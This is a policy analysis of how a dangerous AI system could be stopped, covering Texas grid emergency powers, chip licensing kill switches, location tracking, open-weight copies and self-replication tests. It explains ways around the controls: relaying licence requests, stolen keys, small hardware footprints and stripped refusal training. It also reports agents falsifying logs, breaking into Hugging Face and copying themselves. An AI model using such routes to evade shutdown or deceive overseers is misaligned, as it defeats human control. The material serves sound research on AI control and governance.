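A Texas law, *S.B. No. 6* (SB 6), provides for reducing the demand of large data centers in an emergency. It took effect in June 2025 and covers electricity shortages, with no provision for dangerous AI systems. The law gives the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, more than one way to act.

| Power under SB 6 | Which sites | Notice | Effect on backup generation |
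|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency direction | Sites with a new or expanded connection above 75 MW and backup for at least half of their demand | "Reasonable notice", with no number of hours | The site must either run its generators or reduce its load |
| Forced cuts during a shortage | Most large sites connected after December 31, 2025 | None specified | No power to turn the generators off |
| Paid reductions | Volunteers with at least 75 MW of demand | At least 24 hours | Utility Dive reports that volunteers may reduce load or switch to backup |

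The emergency direction can require a data center to start its backup generators, but not to shut them off. A data center that starts its diesel generators complies with the order even if every computer is still running. The law's definition of backup also excludes generators that can export power to the grid, so the clause might not apply at all to a site with its own exporting turbines. ERCOT can give the direction only after it has used almost all the reserves it can buy on the market.

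Forced power cuts come closer to a kill switch. Utilities must develop a protocol for cutting new large loads during a shortage and ensure that any necessary equipment is installed before a site connects. That equipment could presumably disconnect a site just as quickly for another reason, if the law allowed it, but it would cut off only grid power.

Texas was still putting the law into effect in 2026. Power Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* reports that the emergency direction depends on criteria that the state's utility commission must define by December 31. In September the commission adopted rules for connecting large loads that were softer than its March proposal, dropping a non-refundable fee and extending some deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

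The commission can also attach conditions when a data center takes power directly from an existing power plant. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) describes a July order that requires rapid reductions during grid emergencies. A similar condition could require an operator to shut off its generators as well as its grid supply when an authority orders it to. This would cover new sites, but older ones would need a separate rule.

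In July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators during a heat wave so that households could run their air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Existing emergency practice therefore moves computing off the grid but keeps it running, whereas an AI emergency would require stopping it.

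### Finding the right building

Cutting the power also requires knowing which data center the agent is running in. The victims of an attack may see only a network address, which can belong to a machine that the agent has hacked or rented as a relay. Even the agent's true network address may identify only a cloud company's region, which usually contains several data centers. The cloud company can look up which machine runs the job, but it can then normally stop the job through software without cutting the power.

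The owner of a shared data center may be able to cut a customer's power even when the customer won't help, because the owner knows which space each customer rents and can switch off the circuits that supply it. In a hypothetical case that Colgan and colleagues describe, the agent gives its own firm false logs. The building's owner could stop that agent without the firm's cooperation, but someone would first have to trace the attack to the firm and the building, which Colgan and colleagues count among the main obstacles.

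Training and inference could involve very different numbers of buildings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect large training runs to take place in a few large data centers if nobody restricts them. A ban would give developers a reason to spread a run over many smaller sites, so the paper suggests inspectors may need to monitor clusters of around 5,000 chips. Its example for inference is 128 closely connected chips with a slow link to the outside world.

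At an assumed 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the sizes compare as follows.

| Site or cluster | Chips | Power | Over NERC's draft 20 MW threshold | Over Texas's 75 MW threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt campus | 500,000 | 1,000 MW | Yes | Yes |
| The 100 MW example | 50,000 | 100 MW | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller training cluster | 5,000 | 10 MW | No | No |
| Inference cluster | 128 | 0.26 MW | No | No |

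Electricity regulation will therefore probably make the large training sites easy to find but miss most places where a finished model could run. The register would include a small cluster in a big building's total but wouldn't show that the cluster existed. Tracking chips may work better. Scher and Thiergart prefer it to searching for secret data centers, partly because only a few companies make the chips and partly because linked data centers can act as one.

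How much unrelated computing a power cut stops also depends on the site. A campus that one developer uses for training has few other tenants, so cutting its power mostly costs that developer money. Inference often runs in buildings that also host other companies' services. If the 128-chip cluster were in a shared data center drawing 30 MW, it would account for less than 1 percent of the load. Shutting down the whole building would stop more than a hundred times as much computing as necessary, possibly including the systems that hold the records of a hospital the agent was attacking.

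Switching off one centralized UPS would be more precise, but it would still stop 2 to 5 MW of equipment, about 8 to 20 times the cluster's share. Cutting the circuits to the customer's racks would do the least damage, but probably only the building's staff know which circuits those are.

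## Could AI chips be built to stop without a fresh licence?

To cut power to a dangerous system, responders have to find the building, get inside and know which circuits to open. Some researchers want to build the switch into the chips instead, so that it goes wherever the chips go. They call any function in a chip or its firmware (built-in software) that reports or restricts how the chip is used a "hardware-enabled mechanism". The most useful kind for a halt is an operating licence, a signed authorization that the chip needs to keep computing and that expires unless renewed. No AI chip on sale is known to work this way.

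A chip that stopped on command would be simpler, but the command has to reach it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection. An owner could keep the chip running just by unplugging a network cable. If the chip needed regular licence renewals, unplugging the cable would make it stop when its current licence ran out. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

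In an emergency, the authority that issues the licences would only have to stop issuing them. But it would have to keep approving every legitimate chip for as long as the scheme lasted, and any failure at the authority would also stop chips.

### Inside a licensed chip

Petrie's design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block goes through the same steps on its own:

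1. The block generates a nonce, a random number meant to be used only once. The chip's owner passes it to the authority.
2. The authority signs the nonce with a private key. The result is a licence valid for that nonce only.
3. The owner returns the licence, and the block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has fixed in its circuitry.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance, a counter that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
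5. Each operation that the block lets through takes one off the counter.
6. When the counter reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

That block is small but essential. It might add numbers, or send packets of data left or right depending on the first digit of their address. If it stops, the results around it are wrong and the computation is useless.

The public key can check a signature but cannot make one, so taking a chip apart reveals nothing that would help forge a licence. The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie estimates that after five years of licensing a million chips, the chance of a new 128-bit nonce matching one already licensed is about 10^-25. The inputs he lists give a chance ten times smaller, so a match is still extremely unlikely.

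Attackers in computer security usually need to succeed only once, but on a chip with thousands of blocks they must get past nearly every block without damaging the circuits beside it. If an attacker can safely disable a block 99.9 percent of the time, and a chip with 10,000 blocks works only when all of them are safely disabled, the attacker would get a working chip about once in 22,000 attempts. Real chips can often work with a few faulty sections, which would improve the attacker's odds.

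This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently, but a mistake in the shared design could defeat them all at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several types of block, including one that uses no cryptography. That block would hold 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to reveal 50 of them. With roughly monthly licences, about half the secret would have been revealed after five years, and guessing the missing bits for a new licence would take about a year at one guess per second.

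A compact circuit for verifying signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block that contains it. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip.

The estimate of 40,000 transistors per block may be too low. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) considers it a tight budget once each block has protection against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage. But even if that protection made the blocks four times as large, they would use only 2 percent of the chip's transistors. Fitting thousands of extra circuits into a crowded layout, and making sure that none of them stops a legitimate chip by mistake, looks harder than sparing the transistors.

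### Firmware, co-processors and sealed enclosures

Petrie's blocks are the most detailed of several proposals. The proposals differ mainly in where the chip checks its licence, which affects how soon the chips could be built and how hard they would be to defeat.

The quickest approach would use security features that chips already have. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimates that existing AI chips could support licensing within a year through a firmware update. The chips would need to verify that firmware is genuine, block a return to older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Petrie acknowledged a year later that a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might have to defeat only one component.

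In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed operating licences for AI chips. According to Axios, CNAS says versions of the technology already exist but need hardening against sophisticated attackers. Ansari describes this type of design as using a separate co-processor on the chip to hold a signed certificate that a regulator periodically renews.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, put a second processor beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor monitors everything that goes in and out of the chip, so it could enforce more detailed rules than a licence, such as a limit on the total computation in a training run. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one version in under two years and then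 retrofit it to existing chips.

| Design | Where the check happens | Main weakness | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | The chip's existing security hardware | A single component to defeat | Not rated separately |
| Certificate on a co-processor | A secure co-processor on the chip | Needs hardening against physical attack | Near-term if built on existing commercial features, "requires R&D" if it must resist governments |
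| Embedded security blocks | Thousands of circuits across the chip | Each block is small and exposed | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | A second processor in a sealed enclosure | A single point of failure, with an unknown cost in speed | Requires R&D |

Ansari's scale has four levels: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. "Requires R&D" means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Barnett and colleagues likewise give hardware-enabled mechanisms their lowest readiness grade. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ansari cites their assessment.

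The designs also differ in what happens when a licence expires. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organization RAND that cuts an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. This would ruin a training run, but a model already in the chip's memory could presumably keep running at a hundredth of its normal speed, so an agent could still send a stolen password somewhere. A licence meant for emergencies should therefore stop the chip completely.

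### How long a chip runs after its last licence

Petrie's counter measures operations, so the time a chip has left depends on how hard it is working:

hours left = operations left in the allowance ÷ operations per hour

A chip running at a tenth of its speed can run ten times as long on the same allowance of operations. This makes little difference to a training run, which needs a great deal of computation and gains nothing by slowing down. But an agent that spends most of its time waiting for websites to respond uses few operations, so an allowance meant to last a day could keep it running for much longer.

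Suppose each chip works at full speed and renews its licence once it has used half its allowance. If the authority then refuses all renewals, the first chips stop after using another half an allowance and the last after using a full one. The final column below shows the licensing service's workload, assuming a million chips with 10,000 blocks each and, as in Petrie's design, a separate licence for every block.

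| Full allowance | Chips stop after a refusal | Longest outage that stops no chips | Signatures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 to 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 5.6 million |
| 6 hours | 3 to 6 hours | 3 hours | 930,000 |
| 24 hours | 12 to 24 hours | 12 hours | 230,000 |
| 7 days | 3.5 to 7 days | 3.5 days | 33,000 |
| 30 days | 15 to 30 days | 15 days | 8,000 |

The second and third columns rise together because the chip cannot distinguish a refused licence from a crashed server. Any allowance long enough to cover an outage of the licensing service therefore also lets a dangerous system run for at least the length of that outage.

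Petrie's calculations assume two licences a day, which corresponds to the 24-hour row. To allow for network failures, he recommends licences that last for days, so operators have time to restore the connection or deliver the data by satellite link or on a storage device. Neither schedule would stop chips within a few hours.

The Google Cloud and Cloudflare outages of 2025 show the risk of a shorter allowance. If a licensing service had depended on either company, every chip it served would have stopped under a one-hour allowance. A six-hour allowance would have covered Google's outage, which lasted under three hours, but might not have covered Cloudflare's, which lasted nearly six.

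The authority could ease this trade-off by changing the allowance as risks change. Petrie says only that a licence adds "a specified amount" to the counter. If that amount can vary, the authority could issue day-long allowances in normal times and one-hour allowances once it suspected a serious incident. Chips could still run for up to a day on allowances they already had, so the switch would help only if the incident came with some warning.

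Briefly cutting the power would stop the chips faster, because a chip that loses power restarts with an allowance of zero. If the authority had already refused new licences, the chips would stay stopped after the power returned. A utility could do this from outside only at a site without backup power for its GPUs, such as Microsoft's in Atlanta. The reset also makes stolen chips worthless to thieves, since unplugging a chip erases its allowance.

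The same reset would slow recovery from ordinary power failures. If a campus of 500,000 chips lost power, it would need five billion signatures before it could fully restart. A licensing service sized for the 24-hour row would take about six hours to produce them, even if it served nobody else. The authority would need a lot of spare capacity to avoid a queue after each power failure.

To refuse a licence, the authority must also know whose chip the request comes from. In Petrie's main design a nonce is a random number, so it doesn't identify the chip that generated it. An owner who had been refused could send nonces through an accomplice in good standing. The authority might catch this by comparing each customer's requests with the number of chips that customer has registered, but only if the register is accurate. Petrie's alternative block, which builds its nonces from a permanent serial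 number and a counter, would make such relaying easier to detect. Without some form of identification, the authority could reliably stop one cluster only by refusing licences to every cluster.

### Which chips would have the switch

A new chip design does nothing about chips already in use. Suppose that total installed computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, and that from some date every new chip has the switch. After *t* years the total is *g*^*t* times its original size, while the part without the switch is no larger than it was at the start. The covered share is then at least:

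covered share = 1 − *g*^(−*t*)

Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the combined computing power of all Nvidia chips doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. Barnett and colleagues (2025) cite forecasts that AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, or about 3.2-fold and 2.5-fold a year.

| Growth per year | Covered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
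|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 56% | 81% | 96% |
| 2.5 times | 60% | 84% | 97% |
| 3.2 times | 68% | 90% | 99% |

These years count from the day the first chips with the switch ship. Ansari quotes an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues at CNAS that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread enough. The estimate of four years for adoption fits the last column of the table. If development started at the end of 2026, the first chips would ship between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and with growth of 2.5 times a year, coverage would pass 80 percent two years later.

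The share of computing power covered by the switch overstates its effect, because chips without it keep working. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, installed computing power would grow 4 to 39 times while the switch was being developed, and none of it would have the switch. If a dangerous model needs only a 128-chip cluster, Scher and Thiergart's example for inference, these older chips could run a very large number of copies. The switch would therefore restrict large training runs much sooner than it restricted agents. It would not affect an open model running on consumer hardware unless the rules covered that hardware too.

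Full coverage also requires every manufacturer to take part. CNAS says that countries with access to cutting-edge chips would have to coordinate to get the mechanisms built into every chip. If makers responsible for a fifth of new computing power left the switch out, coverage would level off at about 80 percent. Three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, dominate advanced manufacturing, so such a requirement is enforceable for now. Ansari warns that this concentration may last only about as long as the mechanisms take to develop, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry.

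Of these ideas, only a firmware update could reach chips already in data centers without anyone handling the hardware. Cloud companies might install it if the law required them to, but an owner hiding chips from the authorities would refuse. Retrofitting a FlexHEG enclosure also needs the owner's cooperation, because someone has to open the server. A manufacturer could load the update onto all new chips before shipping them.

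### The case against a built-in switch

Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI, has publicly opposed the idea. Its chief security officer argued in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that a hard-wired control is a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The post notes that CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars contain GPUs. It compares a kill switch to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access to the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in Clipper, and the government's access undermined trust in it.

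Much of this criticism does not apply to expiring licences. Nobody can send Petrie's blocks an "off" command, and they contain no secret for a hacker to find. The Clipper chip was designed to let officials read messages, whereas a licensing authority needs to see only random numbers. Lawmakers could also limit the requirement to data-center chips so that it does not cover medical scanners.

Petrie concedes that sending out about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip may still alarm operators who keep their data centers off the internet, since random-looking numbers could conceal other data. At 16 bytes per nonce, 10 kilobytes covers only about 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would require sending 160 kilobytes.

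Nvidia's concern about a single point of failure is harder to answer, because licensing moves the vulnerability from the chip to the authority's keys. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the private key, all the chips that depend on it would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that an attacker could steal.

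An attacker who stole the private key could issue unlimited licences, and the switch would no longer work. Petrie's design fixes the public key in the chip's circuitry to prevent tampering, so the authority could not move existing chips to a new key. He suggests giving each batch of chips a different key, so that a theft would affect only one batch.

He also suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence. If *n* parties hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures, a thief must steal *k* keys, and stopping the chips takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, since any fewer would leave enough willing signers. With five governments and three required signatures, a thief needs three keys, and three governments must refuse to stop the chips. Requiring all five signatures protects best against theft, because a thief needs every key, but it also lets any one government stop every chip, deliberately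 or because its servers are down.

The choice of signers matters because other countries already suspect American chips. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoor access, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. The regulator demanded documentation of the alleged backdoor, and Nvidia denied that one existed, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. A chip that stopped without an American signature would confirm what the regulator feared, even if the mechanism were public.

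For this reason, Ansari rates remote disablement as politically "speculative" and says better engineering alone cannot resolve the tension. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, inspects nuclear facilities with their governments' consent but cannot switch them off. The FlexHEG proposal would require approval from all or a majority of a chosen group of governments, but nobody has worked out the details. If China were one of the signers and a majority had to refuse approval, the United States could not order a halt alone. If China were left out, it would have one more reason to buy Chinese chips, and coverage would fall.

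Determined governments could also attack the chips directly, using laboratories that can rewire individual circuits, but Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive even for them. He considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture more dangerous, because it would affect an entire production run. He argues that the protection only has to make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and criminals, but should at least leave evidence that inspectors can find if a government tampers with the chips. Leaving evidence is a sensible standard for a treaty, where inspectors may have months, but it would not help anyone stop a dangerous system within hours.

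### What US law is about to require

Congress is closer to requiring chips to report their location than to requiring them to stop. A bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to keep advanced chips from being smuggled to China. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the original bill left open the possibility of further measures, including remote kill switches.

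By early December 2026 the act had cleared its last obstacle to joining the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. That bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland writes that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. As of November, the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Two related bills would give Congress more say over chip exports and press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

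In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the act's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The act as drafted allows compliance through facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, and only the signals depend on new technology.

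The signals would limit how far away a chip could be, because nothing travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it and replies, and the server measures the round-trip time. Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. From a server in Singapore, that would rule out mainland China. A smuggler who delayed the reply could only make the chip seem farther away. But someone who extracted the chip's private key could place a different machine near the server to answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem.

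Ansari cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that setting up a network of several dozen such servers and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. He rates the software version as near-term, a level above the off-switches.

Nvidia has begun doing something similar by contract. On November 30 it said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the US, known as neoclouds, to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). A year earlier, Nvidia had presented the service as optional.

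Fleet Intelligence could help responders find a cluster, but it can't stop one. Nvidia describes the program on each server as read-only, so it collects data but changes nothing. It checks the integrity of the GPUs once a day or on demand, and only on the two newest generations of chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about a fifth of the number in a gigawatt campus. Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

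A location record would shorten the search for a building. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang go further and propose firmware that disables a chip if it leaves its authorized area, it detects tampering or its licence expires. They expect this only to reduce the number of working smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act, as Eastland describes it, contains no such requirement and applies only to chips that leave the country, so it would give US officials no new way to stop a chip in Virginia or Texas.

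## Can a model be stopped once other people hold its weights?

Once other people hold a model's weights, nobody can be sure of stopping every copy. The holder of a copy, or whoever runs the machines it uses, can shut it down, but someone first has to find those people and persuade or force them to act. A copy also needs so little hardware that it can run where no cloud company or grid operator would notice it and no chip register would show it.

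### How copies get out

The simplest way for other people to get a model's weights is for the developer to publish them. On October 6, 2026, the French company Mistral began offering a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its own interface, and on October 29 it put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. For those 23 days, Mistral could have withdrawn the model from everyone by blocking requests at its gateway. Since then, it has been able to stop only its own copies. Hugging Face could take down the page, but people could keep sharing the copies they already had. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that after an open release the developer's ability to monitor users and withdraw the model is "lost permanently". SB 1047's shutdown duty would not have covered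 such copies.

Mistral keeps some legal control through its license, which lets people modify the model and use it commercially but requires companies to get a separate license to offer it as a service. If Mistral refused or ended those separate licenses, law-abiding hosting companies would stop serving the model, and people without suitable hardware would lose the easiest way to use it. Someone running a copy in secret could still ignore the license.

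A stolen copy is harder to trace than a published one, because the developer may not know it exists. The developer also cannot cancel stolen weights as it could a stolen password, because the model runs without contacting the developer. Only the thief can stop the copy, unless it runs on rented machines and the company renting them out learns what is running on them.

Customers who run a private copy of a closed-weight model can switch it off themselves, but they may not be ready to do so quickly. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that 79 percent of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The survey covered AI agents of every kind, so companies that run a private copy of a frontier model may be better prepared.

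A model could also copy itself if an agent got hold of its own weights and ran them on another machine. The machine's owner could shut down the copy but might not know it was there.

| How the copy gets out | Who could still stop it | How | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights | Each user, or the company hosting the copy | Shut down the program | Nobody has a list of users |
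| A thief copies the weights | The thief, or a company renting machines to the thief | Close the account or seize the machines | The thief hides and may own the hardware |
| A customer runs a private copy | The customer, and sometimes the developer | Shut it down, or refuse to renew the software license | A refusal can take days to work, and some copies need no renewal |
| The model copies itself | The machine's owner or host | Shut down the machine | The owner may not know about the copy |

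### What one copy needs

A model runs well only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips. The memory they take up depends on the number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and on how precisely the chips store each one:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Mistral Large 4 reportedly has 1.05 trillion parameters. The table shows how many 80 GB chips its weights would fill at three levels of precision.

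| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | 80 GB chips needed | Servers with eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,100 GB | 27 | 4 |
| 8 | 1,050 GB | 14 | 2 |
| 4 | 525 GB | 7 | 1 |

At 4 bits, the model fits on one eight-chip server with 640 GB of memory, leaving 115 GB for the text it is working on. Rounding the weights to 4 bits makes the model slightly less accurate, but usually not enough to deter someone who wants a working copy. Every example in Mistral's documentation runs the model on eight GPUs, news.at reports, and Mistral also offers a compressed version for Nvidia's latest chips.

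One server can also run Mistral Large 4 at a useful speed because only about 52 billion of its parameters, or 5 percent, are active at a time. The model has 128 specialized subnetworks and uses only four of them, plus one shared subnetwork, at each step. The inactive parameters must stay in memory but require no computation.

Training takes far more hardware. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips, according to t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026), 475 times as many as the server needs. The ratio was similar for the previous version, the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3, which Mistral trained on 3,000 GPUs and which would also fit on one server at 4 bits.

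At the 2 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, the server would draw 16 kilowatts, about as much as two home car chargers. An ordinary office or workshop could supply that. Even the training cluster, at 7.6 MW, would on its own fall below the 20 MW threshold in NERC's draft rules for registering large loads.

Smaller models don't need a server. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter and fits on a good gaming graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year (*Open-weight models*). If that continues, home computers will be able to run models as capable as those that only developers and cloud companies could run a year earlier.

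### What a halt of closed models would deny to others

If every developer of closed-weight models halted them on the same day while developers of open-weight models carried on, the halt would keep the most advanced capabilities from everyone else only until open models caught up.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on the index when it came out on April 20. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher the previous November, so Kimi was at least five months behind.

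The simplest estimate is therefore that a halt would keep others from having the capabilities of closed models for about four months. The delay could be longer, because open developers would have to close the whole gap at their own pace. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2 in late January, so the company gained 3.4 points in just under three months. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take about six and a half months. This estimate is rough because it is based on two models from one company.

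Other measurements give similar or longer lags.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

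AISI treats its result for long attacks as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The lag may be longer than most of these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag would actually be nearly eight months. It also notes that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may serve degraded versions.

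A halt might also slow open developers. Developers can improve a model by training it on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. If open developers rely on closed models for this, a halt would cut off their supply of these outputs. But they could still improve their existing models with more training and better software.

The strongest objection to a figure of four months is that developers withhold their best models or release them only with restrictions. Mythos 5, for example, went only to selected cybersecurity partners. AISI describes the cybersecurity gains of two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest it has seen, and warns that the recent lag does not predict whether open models will match them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably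 the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out in June, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

A lag measured in months can also hide how far ahead the best model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes this point with another index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June. The closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 was already at 60.

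The evidence supports the objection, so a halt of the strongest models could deny their capabilities to others for much longer than four months. But most people never had access to a withheld model, so if it is halted, only its developer and a few partners lose the capability, and in the case of Mythos 5 most of those partners are defenders. A halt may still be worthwhile if the model itself is the danger, as it was when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It does less to keep a capability away from criminals, because they already lack access to withheld models, and open models cannot be recalled.

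Open models can already do damage. In October, Epoch reported that Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Such models are also cheap to run. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

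Safeguards built into the weights offer limited protection. Mistral says its new model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate the company has measured in an open model. But AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse, and safeguards hardly impeded AISI's own tests of open models.

AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. In a general halt of closed models, defenders would lose access to them while that time ran out. Officials considering a halt would have to weigh that loss against the danger of leaving the models running.

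### Models that copy themselves

AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, uses 20 evaluations to test some of the skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of them, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent. The models did best at the early stages of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled with the later stages of getting a copy running on a new machine and keeping access to it.

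AISI judged at the end of 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require a model to succeed at several stages in a row without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60 percent chance of success at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. Ten independent attempts would give it a 75 percent chance of at least one success, but each failure could alert someone.

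AISI argues that a model that cannot do all of the benchmark's component tasks probably cannot replicate itself, but does not claim that a model that can do them all would succeed. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate without being told to. At that time, AISI had seen no evidence of models doing so.

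In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some models had copied themselves onto another computer in a controlled network after researchers instructed them to. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, as saying that the world is rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI".

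Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved, thought the result was probably a first but warned against reading too much into it. The researchers had deliberately put weaknesses in the test computers, and he compared such environments to "soft jelly". He said moving 100 GB through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable. A 4-bit copy of Mistral Large 4 is more than five times that size.

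Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that in newer tests, which Anthropic published in October, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish. The tests were simplified, with some security steps removed. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could also replicate, but Reuters reports that they struggled to complete the whole process.

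Removing security steps makes success easier, so the results don't show that any of these models could spread across well-defended networks. They do make AISI's 2025 tests, in which models struggled with the later stages, less reassuring. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, so nobody can withdraw it, and anyone who has downloaded it can tell it to try to copy itself. Whether it would choose to do so therefore matters less than it would for a closed model.

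A model's size currently offers some protection. A model with fewer than 30 billion parameters could run unnoticed on an ordinary gaming computer, but models this small struggled in Anthropic's tests. A much larger model needs expensive servers, which are fewer and more likely to be monitored. This protection may not last. AISI found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched the best closed models of February 2026 on its separate cybersecurity tasks. If consumer-sized models catch up within a year, as Epoch found in 2025, some could reach a similar level on those tasks by early 2027. Replication may take them longer, since open models lag further behind on long tasks.

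### Finding the copies

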